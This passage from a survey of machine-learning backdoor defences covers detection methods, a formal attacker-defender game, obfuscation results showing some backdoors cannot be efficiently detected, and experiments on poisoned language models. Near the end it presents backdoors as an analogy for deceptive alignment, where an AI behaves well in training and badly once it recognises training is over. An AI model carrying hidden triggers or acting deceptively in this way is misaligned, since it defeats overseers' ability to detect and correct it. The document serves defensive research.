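| Clustering or distance between representations, such as spectral signatures | Clean and triggered inputs have clearly different representations | The two groups overlap |
| Search for a trigger of a particular kind | The trigger is small or has a known shape | The trigger is a realistic object, such as a hat |
| Filtering by effect on training | Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | The attack is clean-label |
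| Training that guarantees resistance to a limited number of poisoned examples | Features too common for the attacker to fake are enough for good accuracy | The task depends on features that occur in few examples |
| Altering the input, such as STRIP or TeCo | Triggers and ordinary features respond differently to the alteration | The trigger is source-specific or looks natural |
| Functional attribution | The backdoor uses parts of the weights that clean predictions barely use | The trigger is also an ordinary feature |
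| Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning | The base model is clean, and the backdoor is a prominent part of the change | The attacker poisoned the base model |
| Checking against a second model, such as PRISM | The second model knows the task and doesn't share the backdoor | The images are unfamiliar to it, or it has the same backdoor |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

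Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption linked to the success of the attack. They define a feature as anything that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Its strength is the effect of adding one more training example that has it:

g(k) = average model output on an example with the feature, when k other training examples have it

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here, the model output is how strongly the model favours the label given in the dataset. Training on one more picture of a rare dog breed can help the model a lot on other pictures of that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes almost nothing.

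They assume the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of training examples. For a successful backdoor, g must be low when no training example has the trigger and high when all the poisoned ones are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a trigger instead, and a defender would have no reason to flag one and not the other.

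The method cleans a training set as follows:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For every example, estimate how much the presence of each other example raises the models' output on it.
3. Search for groups of examples that strongly support one another. The number of poisoned examples is unknown, so try several group sizes, with 1,000 random starts for each.
4. Score each example by how often it appears in these groups, remove the top 10% and retrain.

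Khaddaj and colleagues tested their defence against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. The retrained models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Against one of the attacks, accuracy on triggered images was 20% without a defence, 31% with spectral signatures and 85% with the new defence.

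The method was still sensitive to the poisoning rate. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, half of the training set contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUROC for separating poisoned images from clean ones by strength was 0.61. The AUROC rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained the models on 30% of the data instead. They diagnosed the problem by looking at the images they had poisoned, which a defender couldn't do. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature is a natural one, and the method would still remove 10% of the data.

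### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, avoid the question of which features are natural. They assume that there was an original function and that the attacker altered it. Each function labels every input 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class F, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The game has four steps:

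1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but can disagree on at most a share η of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of 50%, and must decide which it is.

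The class F is η-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The defender has a complete description of the function and can run it on random inputs from D, but never sees the other version.

Christiano and colleagues write η as ε. It is an upper limit on the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, not a poisoning rate. The defender knows this limit, much as a user of spectral signatures must know an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples.

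High confidence in this game doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Half of the rounds contain the trigger, so a defender who wins 99% of all rounds could still have an FPR of up to 2%.

#### Why the trigger is random

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that if the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than guess. The attacker would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender couldn't tell which answer was wrong.

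The attacker must also choose f before learning the trigger x*. Suppose every function in F returns 1 for a single password and 0 for every other input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an original function whose password was x*, and a backdoored one with a different random password. This would remove a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender could not tell the two functions apart, because in both cases the defender would receive a function with a random password and an unrelated input.

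### With unlimited computation

The first theorem depends on the VC dimension of F, written d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. It also determines roughly how many examples are needed to learn a function in F. Christiano and colleagues prove that even the best defender loses with a probability proportional to dη, up to the 50% expected from guessing. Reliable defence is therefore possible only if η is much smaller than 1/d, so a class that takes more examples to learn is also harder to defend.

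The defender's strategy is to learn what the function would probably have answered without the backdoor:

1. Draw about 1/(5η) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of the input in question.
3. Repeat with new random inputs many times and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer.

The backdoor changes the answers to at most a share η of inputs, so each sample has at most about a one in five chance of containing a changed answer. Most samples therefore contain only answers from the original function f. Predictions based on these samples usually match f, which disagrees with the backdoored function f* on the trigger.

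With enough votes, the chance of losing is at most about 15dη. When d is 100, this bound is 0.15% if η is one in a million and 15% if η is one in 10,000.

When η is at least 1/d, the attacker can choose d inputs that F can label in every possible way, make them equally likely and give them random labels. If the attacker then changes one label, the labelling is still random, and the other inputs contain no information about the original label.

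ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, the bound guarantees 99% confidence only if η is below about one in 12 trillion. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, so the strategy might still work when η is far above that limit. But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so a practical defender would have to replace it with ordinary training.

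### With limited computation

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can win with any desired confidence in polynomial time, provided η is small enough. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n and of 1/δ. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in it from random examples. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the algorithm to make the predictions in the voting strategy.

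The reverse is false, so defence can be easier than learning. The proof uses a class of 2ⁿ random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't alter one slightly without leaving the class. The proof assumes that every program can consult a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds without one.

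#### A defence that reads the mechanism

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf is. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no examples.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and η is one in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. A leaf at depth t receives a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of inputs. This fraction can be at most η, so a + b must be at least 40.

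A random input reaches depth 20 or more in the original tree at most 0.1% of the time. The trigger is also a random input, so a is almost always below 20 and b is almost always above 20. A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more will rarely be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its answer. It is closer to the activation detectors described earlier than to the voting strategy. But local checks can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored Boolean formula in which, on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of input values at least one-eighth of the time, so a defender looking for a gate with an unusual combination would find nothing.

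#### When obfuscation defeats the defender

According to the negative theorem, Boolean circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist, one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

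The original function f is an obfuscated program whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. The proof changes it into f* in two stages:

1. Remove from the key the information needed to compute the answer on x*, and store that answer separately. The program still behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the change.
2. Replace the stored answer with the opposite one. Without the full key, the correct answer looks like a coin flip, so the defender can't tell that the new one is wrong.

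No efficient defender can detect either change, so none can do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because f* differs from f on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but recent results haven't ruled them out. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not extend to hard problems in general. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) found weaknesses in some deployed cryptography, but these don't affect the post-quantum standards.

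The construction is far from practical. Vitalik (2026) writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that established obfuscation protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible.

### From the game to real networks

Real attackers choose their triggers, which makes the positive theorems less useful in practice. The voting strategy's low error rate is an average over random triggers, so it doesn't limit the error on an input that the attacker picks. The negative theorem still applies, because an attacker who can win with a random trigger can also win when free to choose one.

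In another respect, the game is harder for the defender than real life. The trigger x* comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so nothing about the input is unusual. A real trigger, such as a mark drawn on an aeroplane, may never occur in clean traffic. A new model trained on the backdoored model's answers to unmarked images would probably not learn that backdoor, and would label the marked aeroplane correctly. It would be more likely to learn the hat backdoor, because some ordinary photographs contain hats.

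Attackers have also designed backdoors to evade detectors that examine representations, and Khaddaj and colleagues report that these attacks can succeed.

ARC studies backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly when it recognises that training is over. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the system's own reasoning rather than on a random choice. Training a new model from scratch might reproduce the problem, so ARC doubts that the voting strategy would work against it and considers mechanistic defences more promising.

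#### How the backdoor got in

In the obfuscation theorem, the attacker writes the function directly, which is more like a supplier editing a model's weights than a contributor poisoning its training data. Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could detect the trigger. A defender who can watch a model being built may therefore be able to detect triggers that a defender with only the finished model cannot.

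Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this barrier disappears if information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training must then learn a rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

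Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides did no better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

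The proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a defender who hasn't yet seen an attack won't have. Kaneko tried to get these examples from the backdoored model itself using Piccolo, a method that searches for likely triggers. The triggers required up to ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.
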